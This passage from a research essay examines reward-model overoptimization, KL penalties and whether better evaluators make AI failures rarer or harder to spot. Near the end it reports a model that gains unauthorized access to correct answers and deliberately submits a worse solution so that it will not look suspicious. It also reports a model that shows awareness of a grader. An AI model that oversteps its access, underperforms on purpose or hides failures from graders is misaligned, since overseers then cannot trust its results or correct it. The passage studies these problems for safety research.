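where λ is the strength of optimization and plays the role of 1/β in the usual KL penalty. The starting policy picks at random among the best policies available without any knowledge. As long as some of these can turn out better than others, then for any positive amount of information, however small, there is a proxy and a value of λ that give more true reward than V₀.

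The covariance formula above explains why, since for small λ, true reward changes by about λ times the covariance between proxy and true reward across the starting policies. A proxy with even a slight positive covariance therefore helps at first, and the damage appears only as λ grows. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. It does not show whether a particular reward model is suitable or how to find the right λ.

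### Whether developers respond by optimizing harder

Developers might also use a better evaluator in ways that keep it from reducing failures. If they respond to its greater accuracy by weakening the penalty or training longer until errors reappear, they lose some of the safety they gained. The evaluator would be unable to detect the remaining failures, so human overseers would have to catch them.

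In the opening example, halving both of the evaluator's errors reduces made-up citations from 71 to 12 percent of responses at β = 0.1. If the developers then halve β as well, the ratio of score to penalty is the same as before, and so is the policy. Made-up citations return to 71 percent, even though the evaluator's average error is half as large.

None of the experiments in this section measured how developers choose optimization strength after improving an evaluator, so the claim remains conditional. R2M provides some indirect evidence for it. The policy moved further from the reference with R2M than with a frozen reward model, and the researchers present these larger updates as an advantage because win rates also rose. Part of the movement probably came from a term in R2M's loss that widens the gaps between scores, which has the same effect as lowering β. An improved reward model can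 therefore strengthen optimization even if nobody changes the penalty.

Højmark and colleagues also note that leading laboratories are greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning. More computing power and the prospect of more capable models are enough to explain the increase, so we can't conclude that better evaluators caused it.

Optimizing harder can also be the right response to a better evaluator. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL limit as the number of comparisons grows, because a fixed limit would waste some of the new information. Their rule is cautious, raising the limit by only 2.3 nats for ten times as much data. Experiments by Wolf and colleagues show the benefit of restraint, since better reward models produced higher true reward when the number of training steps and the penalty stayed the same in every round.

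Højmark and colleagues cite two cases that give more direct evidence that some failures are becoming hard for people to see. In the first, from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In the second, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

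More capable models could produce such cases under any evaluator, so the cases don't show that better evaluators make failures subtler. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving several teams the same starting model but evaluators of different accuracy, and letting each team decide how hard to optimize. Human reviewers who did not know which evaluator a team had used could then count the failures and record how long each took to find.
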